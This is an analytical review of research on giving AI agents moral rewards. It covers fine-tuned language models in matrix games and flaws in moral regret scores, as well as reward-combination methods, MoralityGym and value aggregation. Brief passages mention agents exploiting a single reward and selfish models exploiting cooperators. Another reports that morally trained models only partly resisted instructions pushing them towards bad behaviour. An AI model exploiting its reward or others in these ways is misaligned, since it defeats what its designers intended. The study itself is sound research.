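Tennant and colleagues suggest that the models may have become biased towards cooperation because it was always the best choice in training, or that they may have been unable to take the opponent's previous move into account. The second explanation does not fit this game. A random opponent's last move does not help predict its next one, so defecting is better whichever move it last made.

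The result suggests that the model followed a surface cue, since "action3", like cooperation in the training game, has the lower number and is in the first row and column of the table. A habit of helping others should have led it to choose "action4" instead, because the opponent, too, averages 2 points if the model defects and 0.5 if it cooperates.

### What moral regret measures

Tennant and colleagues scored the models by moral regret, which is the highest moral reward attainable in a game minus the moral reward the model obtained. For the utilitarian reward, they also adjusted for the five games having different maximum joint payoffs.

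All the trained models had lower utilitarian regret in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and higher regret in the other three games. A random opponent would produce this pattern even if the model played perfectly, so it doesn't show that utilitarian behaviour carried over well to Chicken and badly to the Stag Hunt. The next table gives regret as a share of the highest joint payoff, for a player who always cooperates and for one who always makes the move with the highest expected joint payoff.

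| Game | Highest joint payoff | Average if always cooperating | Regret | Average with best move | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 5 | 17% | 5 | 17% |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 5.5 | 31% | 5.5 | 31% |
| Chicken | 5 | 4.5 | 10% | 4.5 | 10% |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 2.5 | 50% | 2.5 | 50% |
| Defective Coordination | 8 | 1 | 88% | 4 | 50% |

In the first four games, always cooperating is as good as any other policy against random play, so a model that had learned the utilitarian principle would score the same as one that always answered "action3". Only Defective Coordination can distinguish the two models, and the utilitarian models failed in that game.

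Deontological regret has a similar weakness, because it doesn't distinguish tit-for-tat from unconditional cooperation. Neither strategy incurs penalties, so both get the best possible score of zero. With a penalty of 3 and a random opponent, a constant defector loses 1.5 points per move and a player who tosses a coin loses 0.75. The utilitarian models scored about as well on this measure as the deontological ones. The evidence that the deontological models used the opponent's last move comes from the record of their actions, not from their regret scores.

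The same games would be more informative with predictable opponents. The table lists the move with the highest joint payoff against each kind of opponent.

| Game | Random play | Constant cooperator | Constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Stag Hunt | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Chicken | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Bach or Stravinsky | Either | Cooperate | Defect |
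| Defective Coordination | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |

Against fixed opponents, a utilitarian model would have to defect at least some of the time in three of the games. The prompt would have to describe how the opponent plays, since a single past move doesn't show that the opponent always makes the same move.

The prompts may have caused some of the errors. The paper's appendix prints one example prompt for each game, and in all five the model defected, the opponent cooperated, and they got 4 and 0 points. These scores are right for the Prisoner's Dilemma but contradict the payoff tables of the other four games. In Defective Coordination, for example, both players would have received nothing. If the experiments used this wording, one sentence in the prompts for those four games suggested that the models were still playing the game from training.

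### Swapped names and reversed tables

The new names did not remove every cue, because "action3" still came before "action4" and took the same place in the table as "action1" had in training. Two further tests changed these cues.

One test, mentioned earlier, swapped the action names used in training. The selfish model still chose "action2", which now meant cooperating, so its moral regret fell and it looked very moral. The models with moral training looked worse than before. Cooperation was still in the first row and column of the payoff table, so the models were following the familiar names rather than the positions or payoffs.

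The other test kept "action3" as cooperation and changed the order of the table.

| Rows | Columns | What the selfish model did |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first | Cooperate first | Mostly defected |
| Cooperate first | Defect first | Much the same |
| Defect first | Cooperate first | Much the same |
| Defect first | Defect first | Cooperated as often as it had defected before |

All four tables describe the same game, so a player who works out the payoffs should play the same way each time. With both rows and columns reversed, the selfish model appeared more cooperative than the utilitarian and deontological models. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the models attached a meaning to the relative order of the two names in the table, and that this meaning no longer held when the whole order was reversed. A preference for the bottom row cannot explain the result, because it would already have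 changed the selfish model's choice when only the rows were reversed.

A selfish model is a useful control in such tests. When a model trained to maximise its own points gets a better moral score after the table's layout changes, the score must depend partly on the layout. A researcher who trained only a moral model and tested it only on the usual table could mistake its good score for evidence that it had learned a moral principle.

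Researchers could also draw the names and the order at random for every test prompt. A model that relies on a single name or position would then cooperate about half the time, regardless of its training. The change would not affect a model that bases its choices on the payoffs.

### Prompts without payoffs

Tennant and colleagues also tried three other ways of presenting the Prisoner's Dilemma. When they described the payoffs in sentences instead of a table, the models played much as before. This is a modest success, since the models must have learned more than the table's layout.

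The other two prompts contained no numbers. One described two flatmates, with "action3" meaning cleaning the flat and "action4" meaning waiting for the other flatmate to do it. The other prompt named the Prisoner's Dilemma and included an instruction to assume the traditional payoffs. The models' choices were closer to random on both prompts, but the selfish model still tended to defect, and the deontological and utilitarian models still tended to cooperate.

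The flatmate prompt is the fairer of the two tests. It gives the outcome of each combination of actions, so a model that had learned to favour better joint outcomes had enough information to choose cleaning. The prompt that names the game doesn't identify the cooperative action, so even a perfect utilitarian would have to guess. Neither random answers nor a lean towards "action3" on that prompt is evidence of whether the model learned a moral principle.

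The same difficulty affects three even shorter prompts, which asked for an action without describing any consequences. When the prompt mentioned a game, most of the trained models answered with one of the two action names more than 80% of the time. The deontological model tended to choose the lower-numbered name. Tennant and colleagues suggest that its moral values may have carried over to games in general, but they acknowledge that it may simply have learned to pick the lower number.

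One of these prompts also gave the opponent's last move. After an opponent had played "action3", the deontological and utilitarian models were more likely than chance to play it too, while the selfish model was more likely to play "action4". Tennant and colleagues interpret the selfish model's choice as evidence that its motive to exploit others extends beyond the training game. This conclusion seems too strong, because no action in this prompt helps or harms anybody. The selfish model would give the same answers if it preferred the higher-numbered name, which meant defection in training.

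Selfish training would still matter if it spilled over in this way. A company that fine-tunes an agent on one competitive task might find that the agent picks similar-looking options elsewhere, whether or not they make sense there. But moral training that spilled over in the same way would be just as unreliable, and renumbering the options could reverse its effect.

### Beyond matrix games

An and Du, who tested their own models on unseen moral scenarios, argue that Tennant and colleagues' test games are too similar to the training game to prove generalisation. The objection is fair because only the action names and the numbers in the table changed between the main tests. *Moral Intrinsic Rewards for Automated Alignment of LLM Agents*, which reports the same kind of training and tests, proposes training across many diverse environments as the next step.

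*Pedagogical Games* describes a model fine-tuned only on numerical games with several players, without any moral content in natural language. The training reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in interactive environments on unrelated subjects. This is much stronger evidence of transfer than results on a new payoff table, because a preference for one action name would help little in an environment where that name doesn't appear.

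The effect required training on an iterated public goods game, in an environment whose complexity matched the model's capability. Two-player games of reciprocity may have failed because a model can satisfy a rule of reciprocity by repeating one word from the prompt. In a public goods game, it has several players' contributions to respond to and no single action to copy. This explanation is only a guess, since the abstract does not give a reason.

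The abstract also omits most of what a reader would need to judge the size of the effect, including the names of the models, the reward formula, the test environments, the number of training runs and how often the model took harmful actions before training. If that rate was 20%, a relative reduction of 35% would lower it to 13%, and if it was 2%, to 1.3%. "Up to" also means that 35% is the best of several results. The finding is promising, but a designer could not yet use it to predict how a particular model would behave.

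Cooperation learned from examples can also carry over to new scenarios and to a different game. In *Alignment Propagation*, Zheng, Hsing and colleagues used a frontier model to generate examples of cooperative play in a social dilemma called the Red-Black Game, then fine-tuned one agent on them. Placing this agent among untrained agents raised cooperation in new scenarios of the game from 26% to 62%, and placing five such agents raised it to 96%. Without further training, the fine-tuned agents also completed 91.5% of their trades in Sugarscape, a world where agents compete for resources and negotiate in pairs, compared with 21.6% for an untrained baseline.

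The agents learned from examples, not from a moral reward, so the experiment provides a contrast to the work on rewards but does not test it. Completed trades are also an ambiguous measure of morality, because fair negotiators and negotiators who accept bad terms both complete many of them. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how the gains were divided and whether a partner could exploit the trained agents.

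Instructions that push a model towards bad behaviour are another kind of unfamiliar situation, and Singh found that morally trained models only partly resisted them.

### Lessons that carry over badly

Practice in several games can also make a model less cooperative. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tested this with groups of four language models. Every group finished with a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish one another. Some groups first played a series of simpler games. After each of these, Claude Opus 4.1 read the record and wrote strategic lessons, which the researchers added to the prompts for the next game.

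| Games played beforehand | Average payoff in the final game | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 211.7 | – |
| Three-round public goods game | 199.0 | −6.0% |
| Two Prisoner's Dilemmas and the public goods game, in random order | 182.0 | −14.0% |
| The same three games, from simplest to most complex | 153.6 | −27.4% |

Each row covers about 30 trials. Payoffs varied so much between trials that the 6% drop could easily be chance, but the 27.4% drop is unlikely to be. The order also seems to have mattered, since always starting with the Prisoner's Dilemmas led to worse results than a random order.

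Madmoun and Lahlou call the main problem "learned pessimism". One agent recalled the lessons of the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma and defected in the first round of the final game to avoid being the only cooperator. Those lessons were right for the earlier games, which lasted only three rounds and so gave selfish players good reason to defect. But the agents did not account for the final game being longer and allowing punishment, which gave them better reasons to cooperate.

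The lessons in this experiment were only text in the prompt and the models themselves did not change, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning on the same games would do harm. Madmoun and Lahlou also acknowledge that they put the games that favour defection first, and that a series beginning with coordination games might work better. The result is still a reason for caution when training a model on many games, because a selfish agent that practises mostly on short dilemmas may carry its defection over to other games. A moral reward brings a different danger, because a utilitarian agent trained on the same short dilemmas practises only cooperation.

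In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem, a cooperative influence that did not last. Ten agents played a public goods game for ten rounds, with GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3 choosing the moves. The common pot was tripled and split equally among the agents, so an agent got back only 0.3 tokens for each token it contributed. In some groups, one or two of the ten agents were instead fixed programs that always contributed all their tokens.

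Without generous programs, contributions usually started at around 55% of an agent's wealth and then declined. One generous program in a group of ten roughly stopped the decline, and two reversed it. In an eleventh round, each language model played a single game with nine strangers and no generous programs. It kept a summary of its beliefs but received no record of past contributions. On average, models from groups with generous programs contributed no more in this round than models from groups without them.

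Contributions depended on which model was playing. DeepSeek-V3 contributed about 4 of its 10 tokens, Gemini much more, and GPT-4.1 very little. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models had adapted to their surroundings without adopting a norm of cooperation.

That conclusion is plausible, but a different result was very unlikely. The models' parameters did not change in the first ten rounds, so anything they had learned could carry over only through a short summary. A conditional cooperator would also have reason to contribute less in the last round, because it knew nothing about the strangers and would never meet them again. The test shows that playing with cooperative partners did not make the models lastingly generous, which is a useful comparison for fine-tuning, but it cannot show whether they had earlier cooperated for selfish reasons.

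The one exception was GPT-4.1, which contributed more to the strangers if it had come from a group with two generous programs in which everyone could see each agent's contributions. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a "strategic mask" put on under public scrutiny. But the extra cooperation continued when the old group was no longer watching, as one would expect if the model had retained something from the experience. This was one significant combination among many possible ones, so the result needs to be replicated before either explanation deserves much confidence.

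### Moral stories without moral training

A researcher who tests a morally trained model on a realistic story needs to know how the untrained model responds to the same story. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) provides this kind of baseline for nine models from 2024 and 2025 without special moral fine-tuning. Its test, MoralSim, places a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma or public goods game in one of three business stories.

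In the first story, two partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In the second, rival companies can violate users' privacy to gain an advantage. In the third, competing manufacturers choose between a cheap, polluting product and a safe one. Each game also has a neutral version. The models get no explicit goal in the prompts, and their opponents either always cooperate or always defect.

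The table gives the average share of moral actions. In the public goods game, this is the share of its endowment that the model contributes.

| Model | Neutral version | Moral stories | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% | 43.5 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% | 48.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | 21.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% | 28.8 |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% | 26.8 |
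| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% | 17.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | 14.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 7.9 |

Every model cooperated more in the moral stories. GPT-4o's rate more than tripled without any change to the model, so a high score in a story would show that moral fine-tuning had worked only if the model had scored lower in the same story before fine-tuning. The models differed widely, so researchers cannot use one model's baseline for another.

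When Backmann and colleagues paraphrased two of the set-ups for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the moral scores changed by an average of only 1.8 points. Larger changes to the situation had more effect. All the models acted less morally when a low payoff could end the game early, and they cooperated less in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the public goods game.

The score counts every defection as immoral, even against an opponent who always defects. A tit-for-tat player would always cooperate with half of its opponents and almost never with the others, so it would score only a little above 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 55.8% may partly reflect such reciprocity, since its moves resembled its opponent's previous moves more closely than any other model's did.

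Whether reciprocity excuses a defection depends on who is harmed. A business partner who breaks a contract arguably releases the other partner from it, but a rival's privacy violations do not excuse a company for violating the privacy of its own users, who have done nothing wrong. Most models nevertheless acted most morally in the contract story and least morally in the privacy story. Backmann and colleagues suggest that this may be because the contract story is about partners and the other two are about competitors.

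This distinction also matters for the deontological reward, because its rule protects only the opponent. A model that generalised the rule perfectly to the privacy story would still be free to violate its users' privacy once its rival had done so, and few people would call that moral. A test in such a story should therefore count harm to outsiders separately from betrayal of the other player.

### Unfamiliar partners and hidden tests

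The tests described so far mostly vary the game or the story. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest that also varied the partners. Twenty-five teams submitted agents to run on Concordia, a text-based simulation platform. All the agents used the same language model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters. The teams wrote only the code around it, which handled tasks such as memory and information processing.

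The agents haggled over prices, agreed on which pub to visit with friends, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages and played small games on a reality show. Teams could practise on public scenarios, but their final scores came from hidden ones with different settings and partners.

Smith and colleagues placed each agent in two kinds of group. In a resident test, most of the group are copies of the agent being tested, with a minority of other agents. This shows whether the agents can keep cooperating when outsiders join them. In a visitor test, the agent is in the minority and has to adapt to the others. Play against a random opponent resembles neither situation. The difference between the two tests would matter for morally trained agents, because a utilitarian agent, for instance, might do very well in a resident test but badly in a visitor test among selfish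 agents.

The hidden scenarios were hard for these agents, which scored 0.426 on average on a scale from the lowest to the highest possible score in each scenario. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline agent designed to act rationally. Before the contest, Smith and colleagues labelled each scenario with the abilities they thought it would require. Scores were about 10 to 20 points lower in scenarios labelled as requiring agents to persuade others, follow conventions, negotiate, coordinate or discourage antisocial behaviour.

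These results do not show how a moral reward would affect performance, because they come from one small, old model that the teams could not retrain. But the Prisoner's Dilemma prompts do not involve several of the difficult abilities. A model that answers with a single action name cannot persuade a partner or object to someone else's behaviour. It could have learned its moral principle perfectly and still lack the skills to act on it in a strike or a negotiation. To distinguish a lack of skill from a lack of principle, testers could first ask the model which outcome is best under its principle, then let it try to achieve it.

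Hidden scenarios also guard against researchers fitting their agents to the scenarios they can see. Several contestants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios than on the hidden ones, which suggests they had made this mistake. Researchers run the same risk if they keep adjusting a moral reward until a model does well on the same few games, even if they never train the model on those games.

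## Combining principles and deciding whose to encode

Two moral principles can recommend different moves in the same game. In the version of Chicken that Tennant and colleagues used to test language models, an agent facing a cooperator has this choice:

| Agent's move | Payoffs (agent, partner) | Utilitarian reward | Equality reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Defect | 4, 1 | 5 | 0.4 |

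The utilitarian reward favours defecting and the equality reward favours cooperating. A designer who cares about both total welfare and equality has to decide how to combine the two rewards.

### Four ways to combine two rewards

The simplest way is a weighted sum, like the mixture of equality and kindness described earlier. If equality has a weight of w and total welfare a weight of 1 − w, the two moves earn:

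cooperating = 4 × (1 − w) + w = 4 − 3w

defecting = 5 × (1 − w) + 0.4w = 5 − 4.6w

Cooperating earns more than defecting only if w is above 0.625, but this threshold depends on the units. Suppose the payoffs are in dollars and the designer converts them to cents. The utilitarian rewards become 400 and 500, while the equality rewards stay at 1 and 0.4 because they are ratios. Cooperating now earns more only if w is above 0.994. With a weight of 0.7, changing the currency unit would therefore switch the agent from cooperating to defecting. Welfare and equality have no common unit, so the weight has to convert one into the other as well as express how much each matters.

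Ranking the principles avoids the conversion. The agent follows the first principle and uses the second only to choose between actions that the first rates equally. It cooperates if equality comes first and defects if welfare comes first, whether the payoffs are in dollars or cents. But the first principle can override any amount of the second. If defecting paid the two players 1,000 and 999, an agent that put equality first would still choose 2 each, because the equality reward for defecting would be 0.9995 instead of 1. The designer can soften this with a threshold. If any equality reward above 0.9 counts as good enough, the agent can accept 1,000 and 999 but must still refuse 4 and 1.

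A designer can also keep the rewards separate during training. The agent then learns every policy that can't be improved on one reward without doing worse on the other. In Chicken, both moves meet this condition. Against a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma, only cooperation does, since it earns 6 and 1 on the two rewards while defection earns 4 and 0. Vamplew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) recommend this approach in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* for systems that must serve people with conflicting values. The approach shows what each policy gives up, but somebody still has to choose which one to deploy.

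The fourth option is to assign each moral theory a credence, a probability that it is correct. This differs from a weight, which measures how much a principle matters. But if the agent multiplies each reward by its credence and adds the results, the problem of units arises again.

### A weight large enough to guarantee ethical behaviour

The moral reward often conflicts with the agent's own task rather than with another moral reward. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) showed how to calculate a weight that makes the moral reward take priority over the task.

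In their example, rubbish blocks an agent's way to its goal. The agent earns 20 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for each move that doesn't reach it. The moral rewards are a penalty of 10 for throwing the rubbish at another agent and a bonus of 10 for putting it in a bin. The table shows the expected totals for three policies.

| What the agent does | Own objective | Penalty | Bonus | Best if the moral weight is |
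|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | Below 0.24 |
| Spares the other agent but ignores the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | Between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Puts the rubbish in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | Above 0.7 |

The algorithm first finds all the policies that are best for at least one weight, which are the three in the table. It then picks the one with the best moral totals and calculates how large the weight must be for that policy to beat the others from every state. In this example, binning the rubbish beats ignoring it when 0.59 + 2.4w is more than 2.27, so w must be above 0.7. An ordinary Q-learner trained with such a weight learned to use the bin.

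Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved that a large enough weight exists if at least one policy is ethical, meaning it incurs the smallest possible penalty and earns the largest possible bonus. They compare this condition to "ought implies can", but it is stronger because it rules out conflicts between the two moral rewards. If the agent could reach the bin only by hitting someone, no policy would be ethical in this sense and the guarantee would not apply. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses a simpler version with one moral reward, which still requires that an ethical policy exist.

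The proof also covers only optimal policies in environments with a finite number of states. A Q-learner can find the optimal policy in a small grid, but a large neural network isn't guaranteed to. The guarantee takes the moral rewards as given, so an agent with a badly written reward would reliably do the wrong thing.

The required weight can also depend on where the agent might start. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* applied the algorithm to a simulation with two moral rewards, one about pushing people and one about rescuing them. The required weight was 0.53 when every episode began in the same state, but 3.56 when the agent had to behave ethically from any state. A weight chosen for normal conditions may therefore be far too small if something unusual happens.

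The same work compared an agent trained on weighted rewards with one that strictly put one obligation first. The weighted agent learned that it could wait before going to a rescue and still arrive in time. This suggests applying a ranking to the results of a whole plan instead of to each move, since an agent that ranks its duties move by move may neglect a lesser duty it had time to fulfil.

Two extensions bring the method closer to the problems in earlier sections. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (2023) extends the guarantee to several agents that learn together, for a particular family of games. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) extended it to several ranked values. Their example is an autonomous vehicle that values safety,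 comfort and achievement (its own objective), and its behaviour changes with how these values are ranked.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, prefer this design to a single moral reward, which allows only one kind of moral reason. They object, however, that a fixed ranking gives each value the same relative importance in every situation. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner should break the promise to save a drowning child, but a child's welfare may not outweigh the promise if the child would suffer only a slight disappointment. They also regard achievement as self-interest rather than a moral value, so an agent that ranks it above comfort will sometimes put its own goal before a moral one.

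Their analysis also supports recording moral rewards separately. When a designer merges a moral penalty with the task reward, the total no longer measures how moral the agent is, because a high score could come from either part.

### When the designer does not know which theory is right

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) looked for a way to combine moral theories without a common unit. They started from the principle of proportional say, under which a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the size of its numbers. This led them to treat the theories as voters.

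Their test cases are versions of the trolley problem on a small grid. A trolley is about to hit X people, and the agent can divert it towards one other person. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, so it assigns −X to doing nothing and −1 to diverting. The deontological theory counts only harm the agent causes, so it assigns 0 and −1.

In their first method, Nash voting, each theory has the same budget of votes to cast for or against actions during an episode. The program weights each theory's votes by its credence and takes the action with the highest total. When an episode has only one decision, each theory casts all its votes for its favourite action, so the theory with the higher credence wins whether X is 2 or 200. When an episode contained two dilemmas and the stakes of the second were unknown, the theories saved some votes, and the stakes began to affect the result.

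Nash voting also fails to compromise. Ecoffet and Lehman added the option of pushing a large man in front of the trolley, and placed two people on the side track instead of one:

| Theory | Push the man | Divert towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting is nearly the best option for both theories, but Nash voting almost never chose it.

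Their second method, variance voting, takes away the theories' freedom to vote tactically. It calculates each vote from how much the theory cares about the action:

vote = credence × (value of the action − average value of all actions) / typical spread of values

The method calculates a theory's typical spread by taking the variance of its values across the available actions in each situation the agent meets, averaging these variances, and taking the square root. Dividing by the spread removes the units, so changing dollars to cents in the Chicken example would have no effect. The stakes of each situation still matter because the spread is based on an average over all of them. In the first trolley problem, if X is 2 half the time and 10 the other half, an agent with equal credence in both theories would divert the trolley to save ten people but not to save two. An agent would need about 87%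 credence in utilitarianism to divert for two, and only 42% for ten. Variance voting also chose the compromise in the second problem when the credences were similar.

Its weakness is that an option nobody wants can change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action, worth −300 to the utilitarian theory and −10 to the deontological one. Without this action, if X is always 10, diverting wins whenever utilitarianism has more than 50% credence. Adding it raises the threshold to about 77%, because the difference between one death and ten is small compared with −300. Some flaw of this sort is unavoidable. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no deterministic voting system can always respect unanimous preferences and always ignore irrelevant options, unless one voter decides everything.

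Voting removes the need to compare numbers between theories, but somebody must still choose the numbers within each theory. Here, under the deontological theory, pushing the man is four times as bad as diverting the trolley, and a different ratio could change which compromise wins.

### Testing agents against ranked norms

Most of the methods above come with one or two examples of their own, which makes them hard to compare. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides a shared test of 98 trolley-style problems. An agent on a grid earns 100 points for reaching a goal. On the way, it can pull levers to redirect trolleys, and it can also push people, animals or robots. It receives no points for saving anyone, so the task reward and the moral score are separate.

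Each problem comes with a ranked list of norms. The agent gets a score between 0 and 1 for each norm, and the overall score is a weighted average in which an improvement of 0.01 on one norm outweighs any losses on the norms below it. With two norms, the weights are 200 and 1. The next table applies these weights to a problem in which the agent can let a trolley kill five people, divert it towards three others, or push one person in front of it.

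| Agent's choice | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Score if minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Divert the trolley | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push one person | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Under the first ranking, doing nothing scores almost the same as diverting the trolley, even though two more people die. A score near 1 is therefore weak evidence that the agent followed the lower-ranked norm, and the scores for individual norms are more informative. The weights also grow quickly. For the benchmark's six norms, the formula makes the highest weight about 21 billion times the lowest, although Rosen and colleagues reduce this ratio in practice by leaving out norms that are irrelevant to a problem.

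They tested four learning agents and one that acted at random on four rankings. Their average results across 14 combinations of ranking and scenario are as follows.

| Agent | What it learns from | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with moral reward | Task reward minus a weighted moral cost | 0.91 | 0.79–1.00 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | Task reward, with a limit on moral cost | 0.74 | 0.47–0.91 |
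| Random | Nothing | 0.45 | 0.05–0.96 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Task reward, with a penalty that adjusts to meet the limit | 0.25 | 0.02–0.76 |
| PPO | Task reward only | 0.23 | 0.02–0.52 |

The agent with a moral reward did best in all 14 cases. Its training used the same norms and weights as the test, so the result shows that an agent can learn an explicit moral reward, but not that it would apply the norms to problems it had not trained on. Ordinary PPO did worse than random play in 12 cases, probably because an agent that heads straight for the goal never touches a lever, while a random one sometimes does.

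Rosen and colleagues conclude that existing safe reinforcement-learning methods often fail in moral dilemmas. The two constrained methods may have failed partly because the experiment set their moral cost limit to zero. In many of these dilemmas someone is harmed whatever the agent does, so no policy could meet that limit. Methods that assume a harmless option exists are poorly suited to such problems, and setting the limit at the smallest achievable harm would be a fairer test.

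The rankings also clearly affected self-sacrifice. The two best agents protected humans over themselves when the norms required it, while ordinary PPO protected itself. But MoralityGym contains no other learning agents, so it cannot show whether they would exploit an agent this willing to sacrifice itself. Rosen and colleagues also acknowledge that a strict ranking cannot represent a tragic dilemma between two equally strong duties.

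### Whether virtue avoids the problem

Ghasemi and Crowley think that rules written in advance become brittle when a situation is ambiguous or changes over time, and that a single reward hides the trade-offs between values and encourages agents to exploit it. They also think neither necessarily produces stable habits. They propose four remedies: learning from virtuous examples, keeping several objectives separate, pulling the agent towards a model of virtuous behaviour, and drawing on a wider range of ethical traditions. They did no experiments, but other studies have results relevant to some of these ideas.

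The evidence is mixed on whether agents learn to cooperate from the example of others. Trained cooperators raised cooperation in the Red-Black Game, but selfish Q-learners mostly exploited the utilitarian agents around them. Cooperators seem to need some protection if others are to follow their example, such as a rule that removes the gain from exploiting them.

The third remedy, affinity-based reinforcement learning, is the most precise. The designer writes down how often a virtuous agent would take each action, and training maximises:

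expected reward − λ × average squared difference from the virtuous probabilities

Ghasemi and Crowley describe an earlier experiment, based on the video game *Papers, Please*, in which agents chose the honest action more often as λ increased. They would like such habits to last when incentives change, but a small calculation shows why they may not. In one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, cooperating costs 1 point. If the virtuous model cooperates 90% of the time, the best policy is to cooperate with probability 0.9 − 1/(2λ), which is 80% when λ is 5. If all payoffs become ten times larger, the best probability falls to zero, so an agent that keeps learning always defects. A big enough temptation outweighs the penalty for departing from the virtuous model, just as it outweighs a penalty for betrayal.

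A habit would last longer if the agent stopped learning after training, or if λ grew with the payoffs. But an agent that stops learning can't adapt, and scaling λ requires the designer to foresee the temptation.

Ghasemi and Crowley also sketch an "orchestrator" that combines the three traditions. A filter first blocks forbidden actions, and a router then selects a virtue policy or a utilitarian policy according to the context. This would answer Knoks and Slavkovik's objection to fixed rankings, since the priorities could vary. But the router has to learn when to switch, and Ghasemi and Crowley suggest training it for long-term social cooperation and reputation. Choosing those goals is also a moral decision, and it determines which theory takes priority when the theories conflict.

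### Who chooses the principle

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the researchers chose the principle. This is harmless in a matrix game but harder to defend in a product used by millions of people. Vishwanath and colleagues could identify who decided the ethics, whether a designer, user, expert or group, in only 14 of the studies they reviewed, and most of the others did not specify. They ask researchers to report their moral assumptions, because those who build on the work may otherwise adopt them without noticing.

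MoralityGym is unusually open in this respect, which makes its rankings easy to dispute. One treats harm to humans as worse than harm to animals, and harm to animals as worse than harm to robots. Rosen and colleagues support it with psychological studies of how people judge such harm, and with the argument that human welfare is more complex than that of animals. The studies describe what people think, which does not settle what an agent ought to do. Even someone who agrees with the order may not accept a strict ranking, in which a minor injury to one person could outweigh the deaths of any number of animals.

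Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that a designer could share the decision by surveying the people affected and setting the credences to match. If 60% of them favoured one theory, it would get a credence of 60%. That may be a fair way to divide influence, although it measures a theory's popularity, not how likely it is to be true. Ecoffet and Lehman's method also lets designers change the credences later without retraining the agent, which would help if opinions shifted.

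Another approach tailors answers to each user's values. In *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, Dognin, Rios and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned five copies of a 12-billion-parameter language model, one each for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Another model then combined their answers using a profile of the user's values. The copies conformed to their assigned values in 92–99% of answers, up from 74–92% before training, but these figures come from the same classifiers that supplied the rewards. For the combined answers, Dognin and colleagues measured how many words and phrases matched a reference answer, which is weak evidence of moral agreement.

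Personal profiles also leave out everybody except the user. Dognin and colleagues give the example of a company deciding whether to automate a factory, which could save money but put employees out of work. If the company's managers set the profile, the system will reflect their view of how much the employees' welfare matters. In a social dilemma the user is one of the players, so an agent that adopts the user's values may act selfishly on the user's behalf.

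Cultures differ in which values they hold, not only in how they weight the same five. Ghasemi and Crowley mention the Confucian idea of *ren*, which they connect with obligations that depend on a person's role, and the Daoist idea of *wu-wei*, which might favour low-impact actions that others can reverse. Neither fits easily into a formula based on payoffs or on betrayal. Ghasemi and Crowley don't claim that any of these ideas is universal, and ask only that benchmark designers state which values they assume.

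### Written rewards, learned rewards or both

The best argument for learning values from people is that people can judge cases nobody anticipated. Someone who reads a negotiation can often tell whether one side acted in bad faith, even if they could not have defined bad faith beforehand. A learned reward can also include many people's judgements and change as those judgements change. It might also help with the problem of units, since Ecoffet and Lehman suggest inferring a common scale from how experts act when they are unsure which moral theory is right.

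People can dispute a written principle, and anyone can calculate what it recommends. Without the formula, nobody could have shown that the utilitarian language models were violating their principle when they cooperated in Defective Coordination. Knoks and Slavkovik add that when an agent is trained on human feedback, the only justification for its decisions is that they maximised its reward, and its moral behaviour does not carry over to new environments. Agents trained on written rewards can have the second problem too, as the utilitarian language models did.

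In *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) propose combining written rewards, which would provide a transparent foundation of shared values, with learned reward models, which would adapt the agent to the moral preferences of particular users. This is a position paper without experiments. The learned model's scores have no fixed unit, so if a designer simply adds the two rewards, a penalty of 3 for betrayal could be overwhelming or trivial. Giving the written principle priority over the learned scores would avoid this problem.

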